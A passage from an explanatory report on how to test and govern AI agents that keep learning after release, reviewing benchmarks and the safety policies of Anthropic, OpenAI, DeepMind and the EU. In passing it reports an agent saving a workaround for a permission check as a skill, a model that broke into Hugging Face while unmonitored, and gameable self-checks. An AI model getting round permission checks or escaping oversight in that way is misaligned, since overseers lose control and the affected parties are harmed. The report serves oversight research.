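Here d is the level the question demands, a is the model's ability, and k sets how steeply success falls as questions get harder. When d equals a, the chance of success is 50%.

Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, answered 62% of the selected natural science questions, and its ability on that scale was 4.3. Repeating the hardest questions many times would have lowered its average score below 40% but left its ability at 4.3. A developer testing an agent that learns can therefore replace the questions between tests and still compare ability levels.

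A profile can also explain a failure. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its level on the second scale is too low, however good it is on the third.

Prunty and colleagues adapted this approach to office work. The 18 abilities in their study fall into four groups: memory, control of attention and plans, understanding of objects and space, and social communication. Most adults can meet a demand at level 1, but only a small minority can at level 5. The researchers profiled six AI systems and found that levels varied more between abilities than between model families. With such an uneven profile, it is unsafe to assume that an AI system that is very good at one intellectual task can handle the basics of another, as a person usually can.

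Profiles taken before and after Absolute Zero's training on small programs would have shown its progress in mathematics, even to a developer who had not thought to look for it, because one of the scales covers quantitative reasoning. But they would not have shown anything like the mid-jump throw, which is knowledge about one particular world. The questions that Zhou and colleagues used are also all in text, and most require no understanding of other minds, which an agent would need to deceive someone. A developer who wants a profile to cover deception or tool use has to add suitable tests.

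### Learning measured against its cost

A series of profiles or scores shows how much an agent has improved, but not how fast it is likely to keep improving. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) measured how efficiently agents turn experience into better results. Their agents played chess, Go, the board game Hex and the dungeon game NetHack, while the model weights stayed fixed. After a batch of practice games, the agent studied the records and revised its saved tools, strategies and notes, which it then used in a fresh session.

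In the harder of two chess settings, each of the 20 rounds had 16 practice games, 12 test games against opponents of similar strength and 12 against stronger ones. The agent never learned how it had done in the test games. Plasticity is the gain in the test score divided by the cost of learning:

P = (S_T − S_0) / C_T

S_0 is the score before learning, on a scale from 0 to 100, and S_T is the score after T rounds. C_T is what the developers have paid by then for the model's practice games and revisions, including revisions that failed a technical check. An agent that goes from 20 to 50 points for $500 has a plasticity of 60 points per $1,000. If another $500 brings no improvement, the figure drops to 30. To avoid this, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores and measured plasticity up to the point where the curve had completed 90% of its rise.

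| Model | Hard chess, before learning | Hard chess, average of rounds 16–20 | Plasticity over three board games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.5 | 73.3 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 66.4 | 233 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Near 0 | 36.9 | 298 |

A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Sol only before it practised would have concluded that it could hardly play chess against these opponents. Across the board games, Sol also started below Claude Opus 4.8 and ended above it, so a test at the start would have ranked them in the wrong order. On average, Sol gained ten points for about every $34 spent on learning. Tests at fixed dates could easily come too late for an agent like this, which is a reason to schedule them by how much learning has taken place.

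Some of the agents improved by building substantial tools. Fable 5 wrote its own chess engine, a program that searches ahead for good moves, and repaired it after failures. For example, after failing to win games from winning positions, it changed how the engine handled repeated positions, which can end a game in a draw. The researchers had asked for skill at chess but let the agents decide what to save, so they had not specified that Fable 5 should build an engine.

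An agent may also stop using what it has saved. In the harder chess setting, GPT-5.5 used its saved tools in 96–100% of the relevant decisions in rounds 2 to 8, but in only 32–50% from round 9 on, although the tools had not changed. A late test without further elicitation could underestimate what the agent can do. In Go, Opus 5 improved a great deal and then dropped sharply at the last checkpoint because it made a mistake in building a tool, so its final score did not reflect most of its earlier progress.

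The differences between models are large, but each figure is fairly uncertain. With 12 test games per round, a single win changes the score by 8.3 points, so the table gives averages over several rounds. The cost depends on the prices companies charge. High plasticity in one area also does not guarantee high plasticity in another. Sol's average score in NetHack fell from about 570 to 420 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 improved from about 2,000 to 6,000. A developer therefore cannot use an agent's progress in board games to predict how fast it would learn to break into computers.

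### When an ability appears, lasts and changes

Plasticity combines everything an agent learned about a game into one score, which can hide the loss of a particular ability. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoPathBench, which tracks one ability at a time. Its agents trade in a simulated market that combines real records from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with generated data. Each agent takes the same tests before the first of five learning episodes and after every episode. The researchers test a read-only copy of the agent, so the agent cannot learn from the tests.

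The benchmark contains 1,800 sequences of episodes, of three types:

- Five episodes of the same kind, followed by new tasks of that kind, measure whether the learning carries over.
- Two episodes of one kind, followed by three of other kinds, measure whether the first ability lasts.
- Three episodes that follow one rule, then two after the rule has changed, measure whether the agent revises what it learned.

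Two comparisons help to establish that a change in the score came from learning:

learning gain = learning agent's score − score of an agent that never updates

memory effect = score with the saved memory − score with the memory switched off

The table gives results for four methods of saving skills, in points on the benchmark's trading score. Changed tasks present information differently or involve different opponents.

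| Method | Gain on similar tasks | Gain on changed tasks | How often the first ability declined | Average loss when it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 0 | 23.6% | 3.1 |
| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | 20.8% | 5.6 |
| SkillGrad | 0.56 | −0.38 | 24.1% | 2.5 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 | 13.4% | 3.3 |
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | 21.3% | 3.4 |

In the first row, the agent that never learned anything still scored lower on the later test in almost a quarter of cases, only because its results varied. Without this agent for comparison, a tester could have mistaken the variation for forgetting.

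SkillOpt's ability declined slightly less often than that, but its losses were much larger. In the worst tenth of cases, it lost an average of 12.7 points, compared with 7.5 for the agent that did not learn. Most copies of a SkillOpt agent would therefore pass a test for lost abilities, but a few would be far worse. A safety habit could also weaken badly in only a few copies, but the benchmark does not test safety habits.

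SkillOpt and SkillGrad improved on similar tasks but did worse than the non-learning agent on changed ones. SkillBoost had the largest gains on both kinds of task, but it comes from the same team as the benchmark, so a test by another group would be stronger evidence. None of the methods reliably revised what it had learned after the rule changed.

Some self-evolving agents run their own tests on a proposed update before saving it. When Lin and colleagues compared these internal checks with results on unseen tasks, the two agreed only about 56% of the time. Stricter rules for accepting updates cut the share of harmful ones from 12.4% to 6.2%, but mainly because the agent accepted fewer updates overall. An agent's own record of its improvement therefore cannot replace tests that the agent cannot see.

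### Rising scores without a new ability

Even a higher score on an outside test can be misleading. *Artifact-to-Capability*, the Gomoku study, compared three systems running on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash: Reflexion, which writes lessons for itself; Voyager, which saves programs; and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Gomoku players take turns placing stones on a 15-by-15 grid, and the first to get five in a row wins. The rules make it possible to list the good moves in many positions, so the researchers could check individual decisions as well as results.

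All three systems saved more and more material, played differently because of it, and scored higher on some measure. But the study counts an ability as formed only if the saved material improves the choice among legal moves, no other part of the system undoes that improvement, and later versions keep the ability and add to it. Each system failed to meet a different condition.

Reflexion's score combined two things:

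P(good move) = P(legal move) × P(good move, if legal)

Without any lessons, 49.8% of the model's moves were legal and 16.0% of those were good, so 8.0% of all its moves were good. With one set of lessons, 83.5% were legal and 12.3% of those were good, or 10.3% of all moves. The overall score rose by more than a quarter because the model had mostly stopped placing stones on occupied points, even though its choices among legal moves had become slightly worse.

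Voyager lost all 20 games against the strongest opponent, although in every game it had a chance to win in one move. Its main program first checked whether the opponent was about to win and, if so, blocked without looking for a win of its own. The games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they are weaker evidence than 20 distinct games would be, but the program's records confirm why it missed the wins.

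Voyager lost its games even though it already had code for recognising a winning move. It might have used that code if it had looked for a win before blocking. A test that counted only victories would have given this skill a score of zero, even if the skill had been dangerous, so a safety tester should not find the defeats reassuring.

According to the study, the Darwin Gödel Machine formed an ability and then lost part of it. The table shows the system's main line of versions.

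| Version | Games won against the strongest opponent | Good moves in fixed positions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 20 of 20 | 48.7% |
| Version 3 | 19 of 20 | 70.5% |
| Version 5 | 9 of 20 | 64.6% |
| Version 6 | 0 of 20 | 63.0% |
| Version 7 | 0 of 20 | 63.0% |

Over the same line of versions, the score that guided the system's evolution rose from 150 for version 1 to 313 for version 7. A developer who followed only that score would have deployed a program that lost every game against this opponent. However, the starting program won one more game than version 3, so the claim that version 3 gained an ability rests on the fixed positions. Those positions came from games played during the system's own evolution.

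The study covers one game and one model, and other runs could fail in other ways. Its method also needs a rule for deciding which actions are good. The researchers acknowledge that such rules are often hard to find for open-ended tasks.

### Chance and the order of tasks

The spread between copies of an agent also appears outside the island. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two methods of learning from experience on three sets of web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory saves routines from successful tasks, while ReasoningBank also draws general lessons from failures. The researchers ran every experiment three times, whereas earlier work had usually reported a single run.

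Learning increased the spread of results between runs in 17 of 24 cases (71%), compared with the same agent without a memory. It reduced the spread in five cases and made no difference in two. Each case tested one of two learning methods on one of 12 groups of tasks. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 percentage points when the agent used ReasoningBank. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate in any single case, but the overall tendency is fairly clear.

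Task order also mattered. In the usual order of WebArena, the best known of the three sets, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference that could be chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the agent did 4.5 points worse than it did without a memory. Unlike requests from real users, WebArena's tasks usually run roughly from easy to hard, probably because the people who wrote the benchmark began with simple ones.

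One of the agent's habits was a method nobody intended. A map website sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated the distance between two places with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the Earth's surface. Some of these estimates counted as correct, and the agent saved the method. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the formula later. Whether a copy of the agent picked up the habit seems to have depended on luck.

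Ye and colleagues recommend testing several runs and several random orders. An average over the runs reasonably summarizes how useful an agent is. For a dangerous skill, the developer also needs to know how the most capable copy did, since one copy is enough to cause harm.

### Tests for skills nobody listed

Even with more runs and better comparisons, somebody still has to think of each test. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), a language model does this instead. The model, called the "scientist", invents tasks to test another, the "subject", which can be a copy of the same model.

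The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new type of task as a short program, with instructions for the subject and a way of marking the answers. It adjusts the difficulty based on how well the subject performs. The system then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in its archive and keeps it only if the scientist considers it new and interesting. The subject attempts each accepted task several times. A program marks the answers if the task has only one correct solution, and otherwise GPT-4o judges them.

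With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new types of task, from logic puzzles to interpreting legal texts, for about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue riddle that the researchers could not find online, but it failed to carry out three simple calculations in a row. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end of the run, so the system had not run out of new tasks to find.

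Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also marked the subject's answers, and the automatic marks agreed with theirs fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. F1 combines the share of answers marked correct that were correct with the share of correct answers that were marked correct. The automatic marking erred more often in the subject's favour. For a dangerous skill, such an error causes a false alarm, which is usually less serious than a miss.

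The method has several blind spots:

- The subject only reads a question and writes one answer. It has no tools and no surroundings to explore, so this version could not have found the mid-jump throw, or a skill at breaking into networks that takes many steps.
- The automatic marks agreed less well with people's judgement on very difficult tasks, where an unexpected new ability would be most likely to appear.
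- The tasks depend on the scientist's imagination. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over that role, it produced 2,873 new types of task, including many unusual ones that GPT-4o had not proposed. Lu and colleagues recommend using several models.

The archive can also serve as a fixed test. Lu and colleagues gave the 1,330 types of task, unchanged, to a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. A developer could similarly test last month's snapshot of a learning agent on tasks the agent solves today. If the older version fails despite equally thorough elicitation, the skill is probably new to the agent, whereas novelty in the archive only means that nobody had tested the skill before.

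Lu and colleagues suggest that models could also train on the invented tasks, which would be close to what Absolute Zero does. But a developer who wants to test an agent with these tasks has to keep them out of its training, because an agent that has already practiced on a test will score higher than its general ability justifies.

### How much a dangerous skill could still grow

For skills that developers already test for, such as hacking, they need to know how much an agent could improve after the test. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that eight hours of computing on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, was enough to raise an agent's score on a security test by more than 40% relative to its starting level. The agent had no help from a stronger model or outside information.

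The increase is relative, so a score of 50 would become at least 70. The test consisted of puzzles from a competition for high-school students, and the same budget might produce much smaller gains on professional attacks. Still, Wei and colleagues have good reason to ask for assessments that allow for such improvement, because a test of today's agent measures the risk only if nobody, including the agent itself, improves it.

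### What a sound test schedule would contain

A developer can combine these methods into a schedule that follows the agent's learning instead of the calendar.

| When | Which agents | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning begins | The starting agent, with its tools and thorough elicitation | Takes a capability profile, tests for dangerous skills and saves a snapshot |
| After a set amount of spending on learning | Several copies that learned separately, on tasks in different orders | Repeats the tests with new questions on read-only copies, with the memory on and off |
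| After a change to the model, its tools or its access | Every version affected | Repeats the dangerous-skill tests before the agent goes back to work |
| When a score jumps or an unfamiliar tool appears | The copy concerned and its earlier snapshots | Runs tests invented by several models, and has people read the agent's notes, code and logs |

The spending allowed between two tests should depend on how close the agent is to a level the developer considers unacceptable:

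spending before the next test < (limit − current score) / plasticity

Suppose the limit on a hacking test is 60 points, the best copy scores 45, and the fastest learner has been gaining 100 points per $1,000. The next test is due before the agent has spent another $150 on learning. This calculation should use the best copy and the fastest rate, because averages hide the few copies that change most. It should also leave a generous margin, because an agent can learn faster after it builds a useful tool. The results from chess and NetHack show that the rate has to come from hacking tests.

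Testing everything at every checkpoint would take a lot of work, since five copies and six checkpoints already mean 30 rounds of tests. A developer could run a small set of dangerous-skill tests each time and save the full profile and the invented tests for larger changes, but might then discover an unlisted skill later. Saved snapshots reduce the damage from a late discovery because the developer can check them to see when the skill first appeared and which copies may have it.

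No practical testing schedule can reliably find rare skills. If 10,000 customers each have an agent that learns separately, and one agent in 1,000 acquires a dangerous skill, about ten of them will have it. A test of three agents would miss it 99.7% of the time, and the developer would have to test almost 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. The developer therefore also has to monitor the agents while customers use them, for example with a measure such as EELMA, which can flag actions with unusually large effects without a list of skills to look for.

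## Rules and proposals for systems that keep gaining abilities

Repeated testing and monitoring cost money, and a developer may stop after the first round unless a rule requires more. Researchers argued in 2020 that systems that keep inventing need safety work specific to them. Company policies and European Union rules have since appeared, but they were written mainly for new models and can fail to cover an agent that learns after its release.

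### Creativity against control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish directed search from open-ended search. Someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, so the reward nearly restates the aim. In an open-ended search, the experimenter sets up conditions that might produce something valuable among many other things. The reward is then only a guess about which conditions will work. The paper describes three levels, with room for a mismatch between each and the next:

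1. The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes for, including that nobody gets hurt.
2. The explicit incentive is what the program rewards, such as novelty or survival.
3. The agent incentives are the wants that a learning agent develops for itself.

Biological evolution is the paper's main example. Evolution's explicit incentive, to survive and reproduce, includes nothing about intelligence, yet evolution produced human beings, who developed wants that no longer match that incentive. Hunger once helped people survive, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

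Closing these gaps may also mean losing something valuable. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that people who cared only about having as many descendants as possible would have to give up much of what they value, such as love and justice. They also compare two societies that want the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, including better ways to do harm. The other has a central agency control what scientists work on, which probably slows progress a great deal. Ecoffet and colleagues do not know how to get most of the first society's benefits at little risk, and they present this as a research problem.

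Their case rests largely on analogy, and later experiments suggest that the conflict depends on how tight the control is. Light guidance from people made the simulated robots safer with almost no loss of ability, but the robots could reach far fewer goals when the guidance put people's preferences first. Some control also helped self-play in formal mathematics, which worked better with a Guide that rejected irrelevant problems.

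### An argument from the definition of open-endedness

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, try to show that unpredictability follows from what open-endedness means. They adopt a definition with two conditions, both about an observer who watches what the system produces. Let L(t, s) be the observer's expected error in predicting what the system produces at time s, after watching it until time t. Then:

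novelty: for any times t < t′, there is a later time t* with L(t, t*) > L(t, t′)

learnability: L(t′, t*) < L(t, t*) whenever t < t′ < t*

Under the first condition, an observer who stops watching in March will eventually see a product that is harder to predict than April's. Under the second, an observer who watches until November predicts December's products better than one who stopped in March. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a system that makes scientific discoveries, one of which might be the recipe for a dangerous virus that nobody could have foreseen when the system started.

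The derivation is sound, but it applies to an observer who has stopped watching. The learnability condition means that continued observation helps, so the definition supports continuous oversight at least as much as it supports pessimism about control. The definition also leaves out many systems that matter, because it requires novelty to continue indefinitely. An agent that learns for one month and then levels off is not open-ended, but it could still pick up a dangerous skill in that month.

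Other claims in the paper do not depend on the definition. Tests of an agent's alignment go out of date as its goals change, and components that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. Small early differences can grow, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. Sheth and colleagues also describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which a developer has to limit one to have the other two. For example, a team looking for new drugs should accept slower exploration, while a team designing a game can take more risks.

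This position paper argues mostly from definitions and other people's research. The later studies of self-evolving agents support its claim about outdated tests, since every Absolute Zero model in one study became less safe as it trained. The triangle has weaker support. SafeEvolve, for instance, prevented harm with some loss of useful work, but that experiment didn't measure how novel the agent's skills were or how quickly it found them.

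The revised version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, extends the argument to self-evolving agents and calls for researchers to examine the risks before large-scale deployment. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), it proposes four lines of research:

- oversight that adapts as the system changes
- constraints that still work in situations nobody foresaw
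- evaluations of risks that build up over long periods of exploration
- monitoring of whether the system still shares human values

These are research goals, not finished safeguards. Parts of the third and fourth already exist, such as tests on copies of a learning agent and monitors that read its reasoning. The second is the hardest to test because testers can only set up situations that somebody foresaw.

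### The case for letting systems explore

A society that restricted open-ended learning would also lose discoveries. Ecoffet and colleagues observe that for years AI researchers could not tell how useful deep neural networks would become. A search that pursued only promising methods might have dropped these networks. They argue that a program meant to do basic research needs the same freedom to follow ideas whose value is unclear.

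Open-ended search can also make AI systems safer. Sheth and colleagues cite work that uses it to generate many different adversarial prompts, inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Developers then train the model to resist them. A person who writes such prompts by hand tends to repeat familiar tricks, whereas a search that rewards variety looks for different ones. The model that generated more than a thousand kinds of test for GPT-4o worked on a similar principle.

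The strength of this reply depends on whether people control how the results are used. Researchers can inspect an adversarial prompt before they use it, and it does nothing while stored. An agent that discovers a way into a network may use it before anyone has seen it. The benefits therefore justify open-ended search most clearly where people decide whether to act on a discovery, and they are a weaker argument for giving a learning agent free access to real systems.

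### An agent with new notes and old weights

A hypothetical case shows what existing rules would require. A developer releases an agent that maintains company networks. In tests before the release, the agent could not break into a reasonably well-protected network by itself. Its weights never change, but it saves notes and programs as it works. A month later, one customer's copy has assembled a reliable method for breaking into such a network by itself, from start to finish.

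Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, provide a useful notation for what has changed:

S = (B, A, θ)

Here S is the state of the whole system, B is the computers and software it runs on, A is what the agent has saved, such as memories, skills and tools, and θ is the model's weights. In the invented case, only A has changed, so a rule that requires new tests when θ changes will not apply.

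Gong and colleagues also explain why A matters. They imagine two coding agents that find the same workaround for a permission check. One uses it once and keeps nothing. The other saves it as a skill, earns a high score and uses it again, and a model later trained on that agent's work may learn the workaround too. Deleting the saved skill is then not enough. They suggest checking security when a system decides which changes to keep. In their example, such a check could stop the agent from saving the workaround, provided it detected the danger.

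### Anthropic: reports every three to six months

An earlier Anthropic policy, in effect from October 2024, called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. The interval had been three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once missed that deadline by three days while its teams improved their elicitation, and it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed tests. A rule that required frequent testing of learning agents would also risk rushing the tests.

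The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Between reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

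Neither situation matches the invented case, because the developer has released no new model and the learning happens at a customer's company. The regular report might still cover it, but possibly late. A report may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If the agent learns the method just after that date, about seven months could pass before a report covers it, because the next one may not appear until six months after the first. Even then, testers would find the method only if they examined copies that had learned at work. The policy refers throughout to models, and it does not specify whether a model with a month of saved notes needs its own assessment.

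The method might also fall outside the dangers the policy names. Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by misaligned systems, and one concerns automated research. None is specifically about breaking into networks. However, the list is a minimum, and Anthropic has to explain in each Risk Report how it decides which other catastrophic risks to assess. The assessment can therefore include unlisted dangers, but only those Anthropic thinks of.

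Some of the policy's safeguards do not depend on a new test. Anthropic promises to keep classifiers, programs that check for dangerous content, to guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. A classifier can block a dangerous answer wherever the knowledge came from, including a memory file. The policy contains no equivalent promise for hacking.

### OpenAI: new and updated deployments

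OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a broader trigger, which applies to any "new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered by existing safeguards. Its examples include significant new features, agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability.

Adding a memory to an existing agent could count as a significant new feature, so OpenAI might have to test the invented agent before its release. What the agent writes in that memory a month later is harder to classify. The closest example is the unexpectedly large gain, but OpenAI would have to notice the gain to know that the rule applied. In unclear cases, an internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

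The framework acknowledges the underlying problem by treating the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in use. OpenAI says it will reassess its tests as people's techniques for drawing out a model's abilities improve. Reassessment would make equal sense when an agent improves its own methods.

If OpenAI tested the experienced copy, the method would fall under cybersecurity, one of the three categories of danger OpenAI tracks. The other two are biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. The "High" threshold for cybersecurity includes automating attacks from start to finish on reasonably well-protected targets.

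OpenAI tracks a danger outside the three categories only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The measurability requirement is a poor fit for unrequested skills, since nobody builds a test for a skill nobody has thought of. OpenAI puts some dangers that fail these criteria, including long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards, into a research category. It reviews both the tracked and research categories periodically.

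In the first version of the framework, from 2023, OpenAI went further and planned a continuing search for categories of catastrophic risk that were still unknown. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own step for identifying systemic risks and sets risk levels for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for cyberattacks and weapons.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that nobody had been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

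OpenAI's new monitoring checks the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and has applied it to all of Astra's tool use since 7 August. This monitoring suits the invented case better than a scheduled test because it can catch the agent using the method even if nobody knows the agent has learned it. But a company that uses estimated capability to decide which models to monitor can repeat the mistake it made with the escaped model.

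### Google DeepMind and the European Union

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level of capability. The first version, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Neither trigger applies to the invented agent, since nobody trains it further. The idea of a safety margin applies better. If the margin allowed for what an agent can learn from its own work between tests, the alert could still come in time.

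The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to covering systems that keep gaining abilities. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to monitor models after release and to update their risk reports when a model's capabilities change materially. The code lists further training and access to additional tools as possible causes of such a change. The list omits saved notes but is not exhaustive. Signatories also agree to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

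Signatories must always assess the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also use a structured process to look for other systemic risks. The code has two weaknesses in the invented case. First, a company has to update its report only once it has reason to think the old one no longer holds, and one customer's notes may never reach the company. Second, the code binds developers of models, so if a different company built the agent around the model, that company may hold the notes without having signed the code.

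### Acting on a capability before anyone has observed it

All of these triggers can come too late, because they depend on a new model, a date or a visible change. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, can also apply to something the company only expects. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress and automated research is a plausible major cause.

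Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If effective scale normally grows ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate, not 18-fold. Making every researcher twice as productive might not be enough, since research also depends on other things. Anthropic compares the rate with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI. In July, it added that the threshold is not met if AI merely keeps progress steady while other sources of progress weaken.

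Even existing models can be hard to judge. In February 2026, when an earlier version of this threshold applied, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. The company added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Outsiders would find it even harder to check a judgement about expected progress, because it may rest on details of Anthropic's training methods. The policy allows the company to leave these details out of its public reports, but it must disclose that it has redacted something.

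Meeting the current threshold would not oblige Anthropic to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in the first version of the policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The current policy requires a delay only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. The threshold does bring other duties. If a Risk Report covers a model at this level and omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must see the omitted material and comment publicly.

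In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Because of this uncertainty, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools and paused internal work that did not meet the stricter security requirements. By 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced it that the model did meet the threshold. Waiting for proof would have delayed the precautions by more than three weeks.

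A rule based on expectation would change the hypothetical case more than a stricter timetable would. Before release, the developer would have to ask what the agent's files might contain after a month of work. It could find out by running several copies for a month on an isolated network and then testing them with their notes. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework specifically requires such a trial.
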